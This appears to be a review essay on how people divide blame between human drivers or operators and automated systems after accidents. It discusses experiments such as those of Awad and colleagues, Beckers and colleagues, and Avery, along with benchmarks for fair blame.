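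Malle and colleagues add that people who blame someone must be able to justify it. A later paper on the same theory, *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, describes communities as setting standards of evidence for blame, because blaming has drawbacks for everyone involved. This suggests that jurors, who have to justify their judgments to each other, would look harder at what the driver could have done than people commenting on a video of the crash would.

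### Wanting to blame someone

*What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* (Alicke, Rogers and Taylor, 2018) describes a "culpable control" model in which people start with the hypothesis that someone is to blame and then revise the evidence to support it, a process called blame validation. Observers who dislike someone will therefore tend to exaggerate how much control that person had.

The distracted driver could be reading a message from the hospital about her sick child or checking the odds on a gambling site. In both cases, she looks away for the same length of time and has the same two seconds to respond. Under Malle's theory, observers may judge gambling a worse reason for looking away, but they have no reason to think that the gambler could have braked faster. If Alicke and colleagues are right, many observers will think so anyway. Researchers could check this by asking people to estimate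 how likely the driver was to stop in time in each case.

This account predicts more blame for whichever party observers dislike, which could be a carmaker with an unpopular owner. It does not imply that observers favor machines over humans in general. Knobe and Shapiro accept that people sometimes reason this way, but they do not think it explains cases like the bookends. They also acknowledge that researchers still disagree about why moral judgments affect causal ones.

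In the original roadworks case, most of these accounts predict that observers will blame the driver more than the car. She broke a clear rule, had the last chance to act, and has a mind, and many people dislike drivers who use their phones. An experiment that found more blame for her than for the car would therefore do little to show which account is correct, and it would not show whether she was blamed too much.

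### How much blame is too much

Elish wanted blame to match control. Engineers who work on shared control similarly hold that a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability or authority. Ability includes having enough time as well as skill, and authority means what the system's design allows the person to do. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, relate these concepts to "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. They stress that how well people can control an automated system depends strongly on its design. So if a driver had little ability to prevent a crash, the system's designers may be part of the reason.

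One benchmark for dividing blame is that nobody should get more than their ability to prevent the harm warrants. A second is that blame should stay the same if a machine that behaves identically replaces the human. If it changes, observers are reacting to whether the agent is human rather than to its actions. A third, from the economic analysis of law, assigns fault to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, since this gives that party a reason to prevent the next one.

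This example applies all three to the roadworks crash, using invented numbers. Observers rate each party separately from 0 to 100, and on average give the driver 60 and the company 30.

To measure ability, researchers put 100 attentive drivers through the same sudden swerve in a simulator, and 30 of them avoid the worker. If that counts as an ability of 30 out of 100, the driver's blame should be at most 30.

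For the substitution test, other observers read the same story with a backup computer in place of the driver. The computer stops monitoring the road for as long as the driver did and fails to brake in the same two seconds. These observers give the computer a blame score of 60.

To apply the cost test, suppose the company has sold 100,000 of these cars and expects 100 such crashes over the cars' lifetimes if all the drivers are distracted. A better camera would cost $300 per car, or $30 million in total, and prevent 90 crashes, at about $333,000 each. Drivers could instead leave their phones alone while the automation is on. If the inconvenience is valued at $60 per car, this would cost $6 million and prevent 30 crashes, at $200,000 each. Under this test, the fault should be the drivers' because they can prevent each crash at a lower cost, even though the camera would prevent three times as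 many.

| Benchmark | Blame the driver should get | Judgment on the 60 she got |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to prevent the harm | At most 30 | Too much |
| Same blame for an identical machine | 60 | About right |
| Cheapest prevention | 100 | Too little |

These results are sensitive to the camera's price. If the camera cost $150 instead of $300, preventing each crash would cost about $167,000, and the fault would move from the driver to the company, although nothing about this crash had changed. The cost test is based on what would prevent future accidents, so it suits liability better than moral blame.

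The ability test has a different problem, which is when to start measuring. The driver was looking at her phone, so she had almost no chance of stopping once the car swerved. Measuring her ability from that moment would excuse her because she was distracted, which seems perverse. Testing attentive drivers in a simulator avoids this, but few real drivers are as attentive as those volunteers, so the score of 30 may assign too little blame to the company. Treating a 30 percent chance of success as 30 points of blame also needs justification.

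Some researchers have tried to measure ability more rigorously. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) developed three measures of how far a human using an intelligent system was causally responsible for an outcome. Their earlier model used information theory to estimate the human's unique share of the outcome, which was often low even when designers had given the human major functions. But that model ignored time, which is what a driver mainly lacks in a sudden handoff. It also measured causal responsibility, so using it to assign blame would require a further argument.

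Substitution is the easiest benchmark to use in an experiment, since researchers only need to change whether a person or a machine is acting. But Malle and colleagues would probably say people should judge the two differently. The driver understood that she was supposed to watch and chose to read a message, and a computer cannot understand or choose in that way. Extra blame for the human is clearly a bias only if such differences do not matter.

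Avery avoided much of this difficulty by keeping the human who receives control and replacing the machine that hands it over with another human. The receiver is human in both cases, so they should get the same blame if they had the same chance to act. This comparison works best when observers rate each party's blame independently. If they divide a fixed total instead, the receiver's share may fall simply because another human is easier to blame than a machine.

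### When people blame the machine

All three benchmarks concern blame for the human, but observers sometimes blame the machine instead. Many scholars regard this as scapegoating because they think a machine cannot be morally responsible, so blaming it protects the people who designed, sold or deployed it. A company can avoid making changes by saying that the algorithm made the decision.

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, accept that machines cannot be responsible, because they lack intentions and moral understanding and cannot make amends. But they argue that dismissing blame of machines as scapegoating discards useful information. People who blame a machine are often reacting to a real problem, such as behavior they could not predict. They may also be reporting a breach of trust that deserves investigation. The scapegoating view also gives institutions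 little guidance on how to respond to such complaints.

Killoran and Park sort the complaints into three types, which they call ignorance, diminished control and condemnation. Ignorance covers people who blame the system because they do not understand how it works, which they take as a sign that its designers, or those who put it into use, have not made it transparent enough. In the roadworks case, a driver might say that she had no idea the car could mistake old markings for new ones.

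Diminished control covers complaints that the system overruled people or left them unable to intervene. The driver might say that the car swerved too late for her to do anything. Killoran and Park connect this type to institutions that rely too heavily on automation, and recommend restoring meaningful human oversight. Condemnation is the judgment that the system did something unacceptable. Someone might say, for example, that a car should never steer toward a person. Condemnation suggests that the system's design or use violated a shared norm, and it can raise questions about several parties' liability at once.

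Their main example is a 2023 lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth. Families of deceased patients alleged that an algorithm had systematically denied care that physicians had approved, and that the company knew the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time and counted on few patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. This complicates the scapegoating view, because here the company plays down the machine's role. If the public accepted that defense, the reviewers could end up in the moral crumple zone.

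Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece that draws its three types from earlier research but does not test whether a given type of complaint identifies the right failure. A driver who says she had no time to react may be correct, but she also has a motive for saying it. Someone who does not understand how a car detects lane markings may simply not have read the manual. And if Alicke and colleagues are right, some people will condemn a machine because they dislike the company that made it. Investigators would still have to check each complaint against the vehicle's data and the design records.

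Blame for drivers could be informative in the same way. If people regularly blame drivers for failing to react within two seconds, they may not know how little a supervising human can do in that time. A carmaker whose advertising makes supervision look easy would share responsibility for that misunderstanding.

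## Experiments in which driver and car make the same mistake

In the best-known experiments on blame in shared control, participants judge a human and a machine that make the same mistake in the same car. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five such studies with about 4,900 Americans, who blamed the machine less than the human. This only partly supports Elish's moral crumple zone, because drivers who shared control with a machine got about as much blame as drivers who shared it with another human. Replacing the other human with a machine mainly changed how much blame went to that second driver.

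### The cars and the crashes

Each story begins with a car rounding a bend on a mountain road at the speed limit. Most of the cars have a main driver and a backup who monitors and can override the main driver. A human main driver with a machine backup corresponds roughly to Guardian, Toyota's system for taking over from a driver in an emergency. A machine main driver with a human backup corresponds to Tesla's Autopilot. For comparison, other participants read about a car with two human drivers, two separate driving programs, or only one driver, human or machine.

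In the missed intervention, a man is walking in the car's lane and the brakes fail. The next lane is empty, so the car could swerve and miss him. The main driver decides to stay in lane, the backup decides not to override, and the car kills the man. In the bad intervention, the man is in the next lane, so the car would miss him by staying in its lane. The main driver keeps to it, but the backup overrides and steers into him.

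In the first three studies, each participant read about one type of car and judged both kinds of crash. They gave independent ratings of how blameworthy each party was, on a 100-point scale, and how far each had caused the death. Awad, Levine and colleagues reported in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, that the answers to the two questions did not differ significantly. They therefore combined the answers, so the scores from these studies mix blame with causal responsibility. In the last two studies, participants rated only blame.

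Participants in the first four studies came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and earned 30 to 60 cents each. For the fifth study, the polling company YouGov recruited 2,000 people to represent the US population.

### One mistake or two

When only the backup made a mistake, participants readily blamed it, whether it was a human or a machine. In Study 1, a human who wrongly overrode the software received a blame score of 87, and software that wrongly overrode a human received 84. Main drivers who had done nothing wrong scored between 16 and 22.

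When both drivers made a mistake, the results depended on who was in the car. These are the average scores from Study 1:

| Car | Main driver | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human main driver, machine backup | 77.7 | 53.4 |
| Machine main driver, human backup | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Two machines | 67.5 | 68.5 |

In the all-machine car, the two programs scored 68 on average. The software behaved identically when paired with a human, but it scored 57.2 as main driver and 53.4 as backup. The drops were larger in Study 2, where software scored 75.6 when it drove alone, 59.5 as main driver with a human backup, and 48.5 as backup to a human.

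Awad and colleagues seem to have tested these drops by counting every rating as a separate observation, although each participant gave several. That makes the results look more certain than they are, but drops of this size would probably still be statistically significant under a stricter test.

### Excusing the machine

The human scores in the table hardly support the idea that drivers get extra blame for sharing control with a machine. The paper's title is accurate but easy to read that way. A human backup scored 72.7 with a machine as the main driver and 74.0 with another human. A human main driver scored about 4 points more with a machine backup than with a human one, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance. In Study 2, humans who shared control scored 72.8 and 70.2, slightly less than the 75.7 for a human who drove an ordinary car alone.

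If a supervising human deserves the same blame whether supervising a machine or another human, then these participants did not blame the supervisor too much. Study 1 better supports Elish's idea that the technology escapes blame than her idea that the operator absorbs it.

Awad and colleagues attribute the gap to reduced blame for machines that share control with a human. In *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, co-author Iyad Rahwan went further and said that the public would tend to "absolve technology", and therefore carmakers, of blame. That is too strong, since a machine with a score of 50 or 60 out of 100 has not been absolved.

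Why people excuse the machine is still unknown, but the studies count against some explanations. Participants rated the human and the machine as about equally competent, both before and after reading about the crash, so they probably did not excuse the machine for being less able. Who had the last chance to act also made little difference. The two humans in the all-human car got nearly identical scores, and across all five studies, backups scored at most 2 points more than main drivers and in one study 7 points less. This weighs against the theory that people blame whoever could most easily have prevented the accident at the end.

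The machine's lack of a mind does not fully explain the result either. In Study 2, people blamed software that drove alone almost exactly as much as a human who drove alone (75.6 and 75.7). If they thought a machine could not really deserve blame, they should have blamed the software less in that case too.

The account based on abnormal acts does better. Its formula for causal strength gives the right pattern if people find the human's mistake more abnormal than the machine's. With the invented values from the roadworks example, 0.2 for a human's mistake and 0.6 for a machine's, the scores are:

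| Party | With a partner of the same kind | With a partner of the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Machine | 0.76 | 0.52 |

A human partner lowers the machine's score a lot, while a machine partner raises the human's only a little. Study 1 found much the same pattern. However, nobody asked the participants how abnormal each mistake seemed, so abnormality is an explanation after the fact.

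The wording of the stories may have made the human's mistake seem especially abnormal. As main driver, Hank, the human in the shared-control stories, saw the man ahead, knew that the other lane was empty, and "decided to not change lanes". As backup, he decided not to override. These decisions are closer to letting someone die than to the failures that make supervision hard in practice, such as drifting off after half an hour of monotony or reacting too late when given two seconds' notice. People might well judge an inattentive supervisor more gently than they judged Hank. But the same wording applied to the humans in the all-human car, so it cannot explain why machines got less blame when they shared control.

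The failed brakes also gave participants a reason to blame the manufacturer that was unrelated to the software. In Study 2, participants who read about an ordinary car driven by a human gave the car or its maker 36 points of blame when the brakes had failed and 18 when they had not. When the brakes had failed and the car also had a machine backup that did not step in, the score was 48.5. On this comparison, the backup's failure added only about 12 points, and some of the blame for "the machine" was probably blame for the brakes.

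### How big the gap is

Awad and colleagues found a significant gap in every study, but its size varied a great deal.

| Study | Date | Participants | Material | Extra blame for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2017 | 786 | Short stories, two-driver cars | 16.9 |
| 2 | May 2017 | 779 | Short stories, shared-control and single-driver cars | 17.5 |
| 3 | November 2016 | 973 | Dilemmas | 3.6 |
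| 4 | January 2019 | 375 | Mock news articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | March 2019 | 2,000 | Mock news articles | 2.6 |

In Study 3, the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, and a mistake meant killing the five. Staying in lane is less clearly a mistake when swerving would kill someone who was otherwise safe, and participants gave everyone much lower scores, mostly around 40 or less.

Awad and colleagues drew opposite conclusions from this study in the two versions of their paper. In 2018, they reported that it made no difference whether the driver was human, and warned that their main finding might not extend to dilemmas. In the published version, they reported a significant difference and said that the finding may hold in dilemmas after all. The data were nearly the same, but the analysis had changed. The earlier analysis tested the difference for main drivers separately, with a strict threshold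 for significance. The later one estimated a single difference for main drivers and backups together, and left out participants who had judged the car's programmer instead of the car or company. The average difference was small in both versions, at about 3.7 points in the earlier and 3.6 in the later, and its size matters more than whether it was statistically significant.

The contrast between Studies 4 and 5 is more important. They used the same mock news articles two months apart, but the gap was 10.7 points on Mechanical Turk and 2.6 in the representative sample, with a margin of error of roughly 1.7 points. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so it probably comes from who took part. Mechanical Turk participants in the earlier studies were typically about 33 years old, and more than half had a degree, so they were younger and better educated than Americans in general.

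Awad and colleagues report that 33 of the 40 demographic groups they examined in Study 5 blamed the human more than the car. These groups overlap, so the count is weaker evidence than it seems. A married Republican with a full-time job, for example, belongs to at least three of them. If the whole sample blames the human more on average, most of the groups will tend to do so too.

Study 5 is the best of the five for predicting what the American public or a jury would think. Its average scores were about 69 for the human and 67 for the machine. The difference is real, but it is probably much smaller than anyone who knows only the paper's title would expect.

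It is also unclear how far the findings about "the machine" apply to its manufacturer. In Study 1, participants judged only the software. In the other studies, some judged the car and others the company that made it, and Awad and colleagues pooled the two as "industry" without analyzing the difference. They say the car and the company received similar blame, but give no separate figures. People might excuse software because blaming it seems odd, yet still hold its maker fully responsible. The raw data are public, so other researchers could check whether blame differed between the car and the company.

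### Later experiments

Other teams have since asked people to judge crashes in which both the driver and the car failed. Beckers and colleagues cite several studies in which people mainly blamed the driver. But the later experiments use different scenarios and often different measures, so they test the general idea more than they replicate the original design.

Two of these experiments are based on the crash in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after both the software and a distracted test driver failed to brake in time. *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes* (Zhai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) analyzes public comments about the case and reports an experiment with invented crashes. People held a test driver more responsible than the manufacturer, but they held an ordinary driver and the manufacturer equally responsible. The result for ordinary drivers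 fits the 2.6-point gap from the representative sample better than the 17-point gap from Studies 1 and 2. People may have been angrier at Uber's driver partly because she was paid to watch the road.

Some commenters argued that anyone would get bored and lose concentration while the automation was driving. Others thought that a test driver could and should have stayed attentive. To reflect this disagreement, the researchers varied whether the driver's attention had lapsed or the driver had actively done something distracting. The difference did not significantly affect how people assigned responsibility. If that result holds up, the excuse that supervising is hard may not help drivers much.

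Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Human and machine drivers*, surveyed 1,657 people in China and South Korea. In the study's scenarios, the human was a supervisor, a backup driver or a passenger, depending on how automated the car was. Participants held the human less responsible when the car was more automated, partly because they thought the human had less control. This was true in both countries, for both injuries and deaths, and whether participants rated each party's responsibility separately or divided a fixed total among the parties. When human and machine jointly caused a crash in a car whose driver only had to stand by, participants wanted the driver and the manufacturer to share responsibility.

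People may excuse the machine because a human is supervising it. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people in which a human and a machine acted independently, with neither in charge of the other. The stories covered driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, more blame for either agent meant less for the other. But in the studies of shared-control cars, having a human partner reduced blame for the machine, while having a machine partner did little to reduce blame for the human. One explanation is that people hold a human with any control over a car responsible for the whole car, including its software, but don't do so when the human and machine act separately. Testing this would require comparing the same accident with and without a supervisor.

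*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, casts some doubt on this explanation. In its scenario, a hospital's AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. In the first of two experiments, 260 participants held the AI about equally responsible whether a nurse had to approve its decisions, could step in when necessary, or had no control once it was running. How responsible they held the nurse depended heavily on whether she had any control. So people did not hold the AI less responsible here when a human supervised it, although Awad and colleagues had conjectured that their pattern might appear in other fields, including medicine.

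These findings apply when a human and a machine are both involved. When each drives alone, people may judge the machine more harshly, as Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*.

### Would juries go easy on manufacturers?

Awad and colleagues argue from their results that if ordinary people see less fault in the car when it and the driver both err, jurors will tend to let the manufacturer off, leaving it too little reason to make its cars safer. The public will also put less pressure on regulators. The researchers therefore suggest that federal safety standards may be needed to make manufacturers improve safety.

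The history of American car safety offers a precedent. Before the 1960s, carmakers were largely free of liability for occupants' crash injuries because people blamed crashes on bad driving. Manufacturers had to improve their designs only after regulation established that a car should protect its occupants even when the driver makes a mistake.

The precedent is good, but the prediction about juries goes well beyond the data. Suppose a jury awards $10 million to the family of the man on the mountain road, and the law makes each party pay in proportion to its fault. If jurors divided fault in proportion to the Study 1 scores for a machine main driver and a human backup, they would assign 44% to the manufacturer, which would pay $4.4 million. With the average scores from the representative sample, the manufacturer would pay 49%, or $4.9 million. If the fair split is 50-50, the manufacturer would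 save $600,000 in the first case and $100,000 in the second.

To say that the public under-reacts to a machine's mistakes, one needs a standard for the right reaction. The paper only compares these judgments with how people judge the same behavior in other cars, so it can't show whether a 50-50 split is fair. Someone who thinks the manufacturer deserves 90% of the blame would find the public far too lenient, while someone who thinks a human who knowingly lets a pedestrian die is worse than faulty software would see no problem.

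Jurors would also know much more than the participants did. The stories contain nothing about how the company tested its software, what it told buyers or whether it knew of earlier failures, and a plaintiff's lawyer would spend days presenting evidence on these points. If Malle and colleagues are right, that evidence would lead jurors to blame the company more. Jurors also deliberate, hear from experts and get instructions from a judge. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that instructions and experts can reduce bias, but they expect some to remain. That is reasonable, though a few days of evidence about a company's conduct could outweigh a small bias.

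They also address the worry that people may react differently to real events. Research on this is mixed, but the big differences it has found are mostly in what people would do themselves, not in how they judge others. They accept that upsetting details in real news reports and other people's opinions shape how the public reacts, and that these could push blame in either direction.

The researchers cite press coverage of two fatal crashes, Uber's in Arizona and one in 2016 involving Tesla's Autopilot, as evidence that their results apply outside the laboratory. After the Tesla crash, a rumor spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators later found no evidence for it. The rumor is a striking example of people looking for fault in the human. But two crashes are a small sample, and in the Uber case journalists had good reason to write about a distracted driver.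 The verdicts juries have since reached in cases about partial automation are a more direct test.

The data also date from 2016 to 2019, when probably few participants had used a car that steered itself. Awad and colleagues ask whether the effect will fade as machines become more familiar. If people excuse software because they half expect it to fail, they should blame it more as it improves, and the gap should shrink or even reverse.

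The same studies suggest that manufacturers should worry about too much blame in one situation, when a machine backup wrongly overrides a human. In Study 1, such a machine scored 84, while one that wrongly failed to override scored 53. The difference was much smaller for human backups, which scored 87 and 73. A company that wanted to avoid blame would therefore design its emergency system to step in less often, even if stepping in more often would save more lives.

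Awad and colleagues also worry that drivers might learn to leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected so that the machine gets the blame. This could work when the human is the main driver and the software wrongly takes over, because correcting the software is not the driver's job. It would be a bad strategy in a car with a system like Autopilot, where the human who failed to correct the machine got more blame than the machine did.

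## Experiments in which the human had little chance to intervene

Hank, the driver in Awad and colleagues' stories, could easily have saved the pedestrian. Someone who has supervised automation for hours and must suddenly take over has much less chance of preventing an accident. If observers matched blame to control, as Elish thinks they should, they would blame that person less. Experiments by three teams suggest that they do, but by less than one might expect.

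### Drivers who were not watching

Participants in the study by Beckers and colleagues read about a driver called Robyn, whose partially automated car had been driving well for a long time. The car then encountered an unfamiliar situation and signalled for Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed.

The researchers recruited 250 licensed drivers online, excluded 12 who failed attention checks, and gave each participant one of five versions of the story. In one, Robyn was watching the road closely. In two others, Robyn had been distracted for a few seconds, either by looking for a podcast on the car's screen or by idle thoughts about dinner. In the last two, Robyn had been distracted for longer, either by reading news articles or by daydreaming about a holiday.

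Before assigning responsibility, participants rated Robyn's awareness of the situation and ability to deal with it, each from 0 to 100. They understood that distraction makes a driver less able to step in. The regression results and the researchers' coding of the groups imply that participants rated distracted drivers about 46 points lower than the attentive driver for awareness and about 35 points lower for ability.

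Participants held the driver responsible anyway. Robyn scored about 65 points higher than the car and 56 points higher than the manufacturer. These are statistical model estimates with wide margins of error (51 to 80 points for the car, 36 to 70 for the manufacturer), but even the low ends are well above the average gaps that Awad and colleagues found. One reason may be that Hank's car made the same mistake as Hank, whereas Robyn's car gave a warning.

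The model also implies that the driver's responsibility rating was around 70 when Robyn was attentive and around 85 when Robyn was distracted. People counted the distraction against the driver but did not reduce the driver's responsibility to allow for the loss of ability that came with it. For every 10 points of judged ability, the driver's responsibility changed by less than 1 point, and the 99% confidence interval excludes changes above 2.3 points. This result is fairly convincing despite the small groups. The main caution is that a single rating is a noisy measure of what someone thinks, and noise makes any relationship look weaker than it is.

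The evidence that people blame a wandering mind as much as deliberate distraction is weaker. The estimated difference was about 4 points, with an interval reaching 10, and fewer than 100 people read about each kind of distraction. The published summary of the stories also describes the holiday daydream as lasting "a few seconds", although it was meant to be one of the long lapses. This may be an error in the summary, but if participants read the same wording, one of the two long lapses was really short, and we can learn little from comparing short and long lapses.

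### The "culpability gap"

Beckers and colleagues call their finding a "culpability gap", meaning the driver gets most of the blame despite having little ability to change the outcome. They illustrate it with a graph of responsibility against ability, on which a diagonal line marks equal scores. Flemisch and colleagues' principle that responsibility should not exceed ability would put drivers on or below the line. Many ratings for distracted drivers were above it, especially when participants thought the driver had little ability.

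The two scales measure different things. An ability score of 40 means something like "would probably not have managed it", while a responsibility score of 40 means "somewhat responsible", so there is no reason to treat equal scores as equivalent. The researchers fairly call the line a qualitative illustration, but it cannot show how much of the blame was excessive. The flat relationship between ability and responsibility is better evidence because it does not require the scales to share a unit.

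A more basic problem is that every driver in this study with reduced ability to intervene had lost it by not watching the road. Participants therefore had reason to blame Robyn less, because Robyn was less able to intervene, and reason to blame Robyn more, because Robyn had been inattentive. The statistical model is meant to separate these two effects, but an experiment could do it better by keeping Robyn attentive and varying the warning time from, say, one second to ten.

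In their written explanations, participants argued mostly from what Robyn had taken on: drivers of such cars are supposed to supervise, the manual includes this instruction, and they chose to buy or use the car. Only a few participants mentioned that people get distracted easily or react slowly, and they held the driver less responsible. Of the 250 people recruited, 201 never or rarely drove a car with partial automation, so most had little experience to draw on.

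Some participants objected that a car is only a machine and should not get any blame. They tended to give less responsibility to both the driver and the manufacturer, perhaps because they saw the crash as nobody's fault.

### A manual mode that nobody used

Robyn had agreed to supervise the car. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, studied people who had no such duty but could have taken control. They point out that people like to have this option. In Dinerstein's *The Illusion of Control* (2024), 97 Americans chose between two self-driving cars that were identical except that one had a manual mode and cost 10% more. The participants learned that the automation drove more safely than people, arrived sooner and caused less wear. Most still wanted the manual mode.

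In the next experiment, 136 Norwegians read about someone who in 2035 owns a fully autonomous car that is safer than a human driver. The car swerves into traffic by mistake and hits another car, badly injuring both drivers. Half were told that the car could only drive itself, and the rest that it had a manual mode but the owner had chosen the autonomous one. On seven-point scales, participants rated how morally responsible the owner was, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, how angry they felt, and how far the owner and the manufacturer should be liable.

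Participants held the owner more liable and the manufacturer less liable when the car had a manual mode. People who already owned cars with some self-driving ability, such as Teslas, showed the same pattern. However, participants considered the manufacturer more liable than the owner in both versions, which is the reverse of what Beckers and colleagues found. This is most likely because the owner of a fully autonomous car does not have to watch the road. In Malle and colleagues' terms, the owner had some capacity to prevent the crash but no clear obligation to.

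This experiment is better controlled than the one about Robyn. The crash and the owner's behavior during it were the same in both versions, so nobody could blame the owner more for being distracted. But only the version with a manual mode gave the owner an alternative once the trip began. It seems reasonable to hold people a little more responsible for outcomes they could have avoided, so the result shows a bias only if that alternative was useless.

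Arnestad and colleagues write that people assign humans more responsibility even when they "lack the time or ability to actually exert control". Their stories support this to different degrees. A passenger can hardly do anything when a car suddenly swerves, and neither can a surgeon when a surgical robot mistakes a healthy artery for a tumor, unless the surgeon is watching very closely. But in another story, an AI radiologist mistakes an early tumor for healthy tissue and the patient eventually dies. A doctor who could have read the scan had plenty of time to do so. In a fourth, a financial planner leaves a widow's money to a stock-picking program, which puts all of it into a company that goes bankrupt hours later. People can blame the doctor or the planner for not checking without having any illusion about how much control they had.

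As with the car, a manual override in these stories increased blame for the human and reduced it for the manufacturer or hospital. The manufacturer or hospital was still judged more liable than the human, so the shift was smaller than Elish's crumple zone would require.

The last experiment examined why the shift happens. 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injures a child by mistake. The researchers varied whether the car had a manual mode and whether its AI made errors as often as human drivers or less often. They also measured two possible mediators, or judgments that might explain how the manual mode affects blame: how far the human had caused the accident, and whether the human could have prevented it by acting differently (counterfactual thinking).

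The manual mode increased both judgments, and both were associated with more blame. This fits the theory that people blame whoever's behavior they can most easily imagine being different. But the researchers measured these judgments and did not manipulate them, so the blame could have come first. Someone who already wants to blame the owner may justify it by saying that the owner caused the crash, as Alicke and colleagues would expect.

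Dinerstein reports that participants blamed the human even when they knew that the AI made fewer errors than people do. An owner who lets the safer driver drive has made a good decision, at least on average. Participants seem to have focused on this one accident, in which a human driver might not have hit the child. They may not have considered the accidents that using the AI would prevent.

### Sixteen handoffs

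Avery uses the term "fumble bias" for a tendency to blame the person who receives control from a machine. In his first experiment, 30 Americans eligible for jury service each read about 16 accidents. In every one, an AI was driving and told the human to take over before the crash. Participants answered the question "Who is at fault?" on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), and the average was 12.5. The average was also 12.5 when another group of 30 compared the driver with the AI's developers, and 15.4 when a third group of 30 compared the driver with the company behind the AI.

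These scores are weaker evidence of bias than they look, though he presents them as overwhelming. In half of the accidents, the human had been driving for between 10 minutes and an hour before the crash. In one, the driver took over in a rainstorm, drove for an hour, and then hit another vehicle while changing lanes. It would be odd to blame the AI for that. Four more were minor collisions at a red light shortly after the handoff. Only the other four are much like the sudden handoffs that worry safety researchers. In these, heavy rain blocked the car's cameras and the crash came within a minute of the handoff.

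The following table groups the average scores for each accident accordingly. Higher numbers mean less fault for the driver.

| Accidents | Driver or AI | Driver or developers | Driver or company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight crashes 10 to 60 minutes after the handoff | 8.5 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| Four collisions at a red light shortly after it | 13.0 | 13.2 | 15.9 |
| Four crashes in heavy rain within about a minute | 20.1 | 27.5 | 27.3 |
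| The one rain crash "just moments" after hours of automated driving | 27.0 | 36.4 | 33.2 |

Participants put much less of the fault on the driver when the driver had less chance to intervene. On a scale from the driver to the developers, the score rose from under 5 for the late crashes to 36 for the most sudden one. After correcting for the number of accidents tested, the score of 36 is no longer clearly different from an even split. The driver got most of the fault in every case, as Avery stresses, but the differences between the cases seem at least as important.

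They also help explain the puzzle about Robyn. Robyn was less able to respond because of a lapse in attention, whereas Avery's drivers ran out of time because of the weather and the AI's limits. People may be fairly willing to excuse a driver who could do little, as long as the driver was not responsible for that. The comparison is imperfect because a crash an hour after the handoff also has less to do with the AI, and participants could have been reacting to that rather than to the driver's ability to respond.

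Even in the sudden rain crashes, it is unclear whether participants were wrong to assign the driver more of the blame. The AI detected that it could not see and handed over control, as designed. It arguably should have slowed down or pulled over first, but the stories don't mention this. Participants had to think of it themselves, and few people know what a well-designed car would do in sudden heavy rain.

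Avery also checked whether his results depended on the word "fault". He gave 35 people one accident each and asked them who had caused it, who deserved the blame, who should be legally liable, and several similar questions. The average answers ranged only from 23 to 29. He concludes that people treat these concepts as more or less the same in such cases. With about two participants per accident, the experiment was too small to rule out moderate differences. People who answer several similar questions in a row may also repeat their earlier answers.

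Participants in this group also rated how abnormal each party's behavior was on separate scales, giving the driver 46 and the AI, including its makers, 33. This difference supports Knobe and Shapiro's account of causal judgment, which requires people to find the human's error more abnormal than the machine's, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants gave an average of 52 when asked whether the driver had violated norms, where 50 meant "unsure". So they put most of the fault on the driver, though on average they were unsure whether the driver had done anything wrong.

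### The judge and the algorithm

None of the car stories had a version in which one human handed over to another. Suppose a friend drives for five hours and then gives you the wheel, and half an hour later you crash while leaving the highway. People would surely blame you more than your friend. Without a human handover for comparison, the car experiments can't show that people are harsher on someone who takes over from a machine than on someone who takes over from a person.

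Avery's second experiment made the comparison in a court that uses an AI to recommend how much bail a defendant must pay to be released before trial. The judge has to review every case and may treat the recommendation as only one factor, but rarely departs from it. Police arrest a 26-year-old Black man for assault and battery. Bail of $5,000 would arguably be normal, but the AI rates him as high risk and recommends $40,000, and the judge agrees. The man can't pay, so he spends a long time in jail until the charges are dismissed. Three years later he has not been arrested again, and researchers who audit the court conclude that the decision may have been due to racial bias. For half of the 130 participants, the recommendation came from a human expert instead.

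Participants who read about the AI gave an average of 37.6 on a fault scale where 0 meant the judge, 100 meant the AI and 50 meant an equal split. When a human expert gave the same advice, the average was 46.8, close enough to 50 that the difference could be due to chance. The judge's share of the fault was therefore about 9 points higher when the advice came from the AI, although the judge did the same thing in both cases.

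This is the best evidence for a fumble bias, because it is a form of the substitution test. But the effect is modest (about 0.4 standard deviations) and much less lopsided than the car results suggested. It is also unclear whether people blamed the judge more or only blamed the AI less, since the scale divides a fixed total. Avery also had participants rate each party separately, but he reports no averages for those ratings. Awad and colleagues found that machines lose blame while humans keep about the same amount, which suggests it is more likely that people only blamed the AI less.

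Avery's explanation is moral capacity, the ability to make moral decisions. Participants rated it at 63 for the judge, 50 for the human expert and 18 for the AI, and they assigned more fault to parties with higher ratings. He infers that people look for someone capable of wrongdoing and blame the nearest human.

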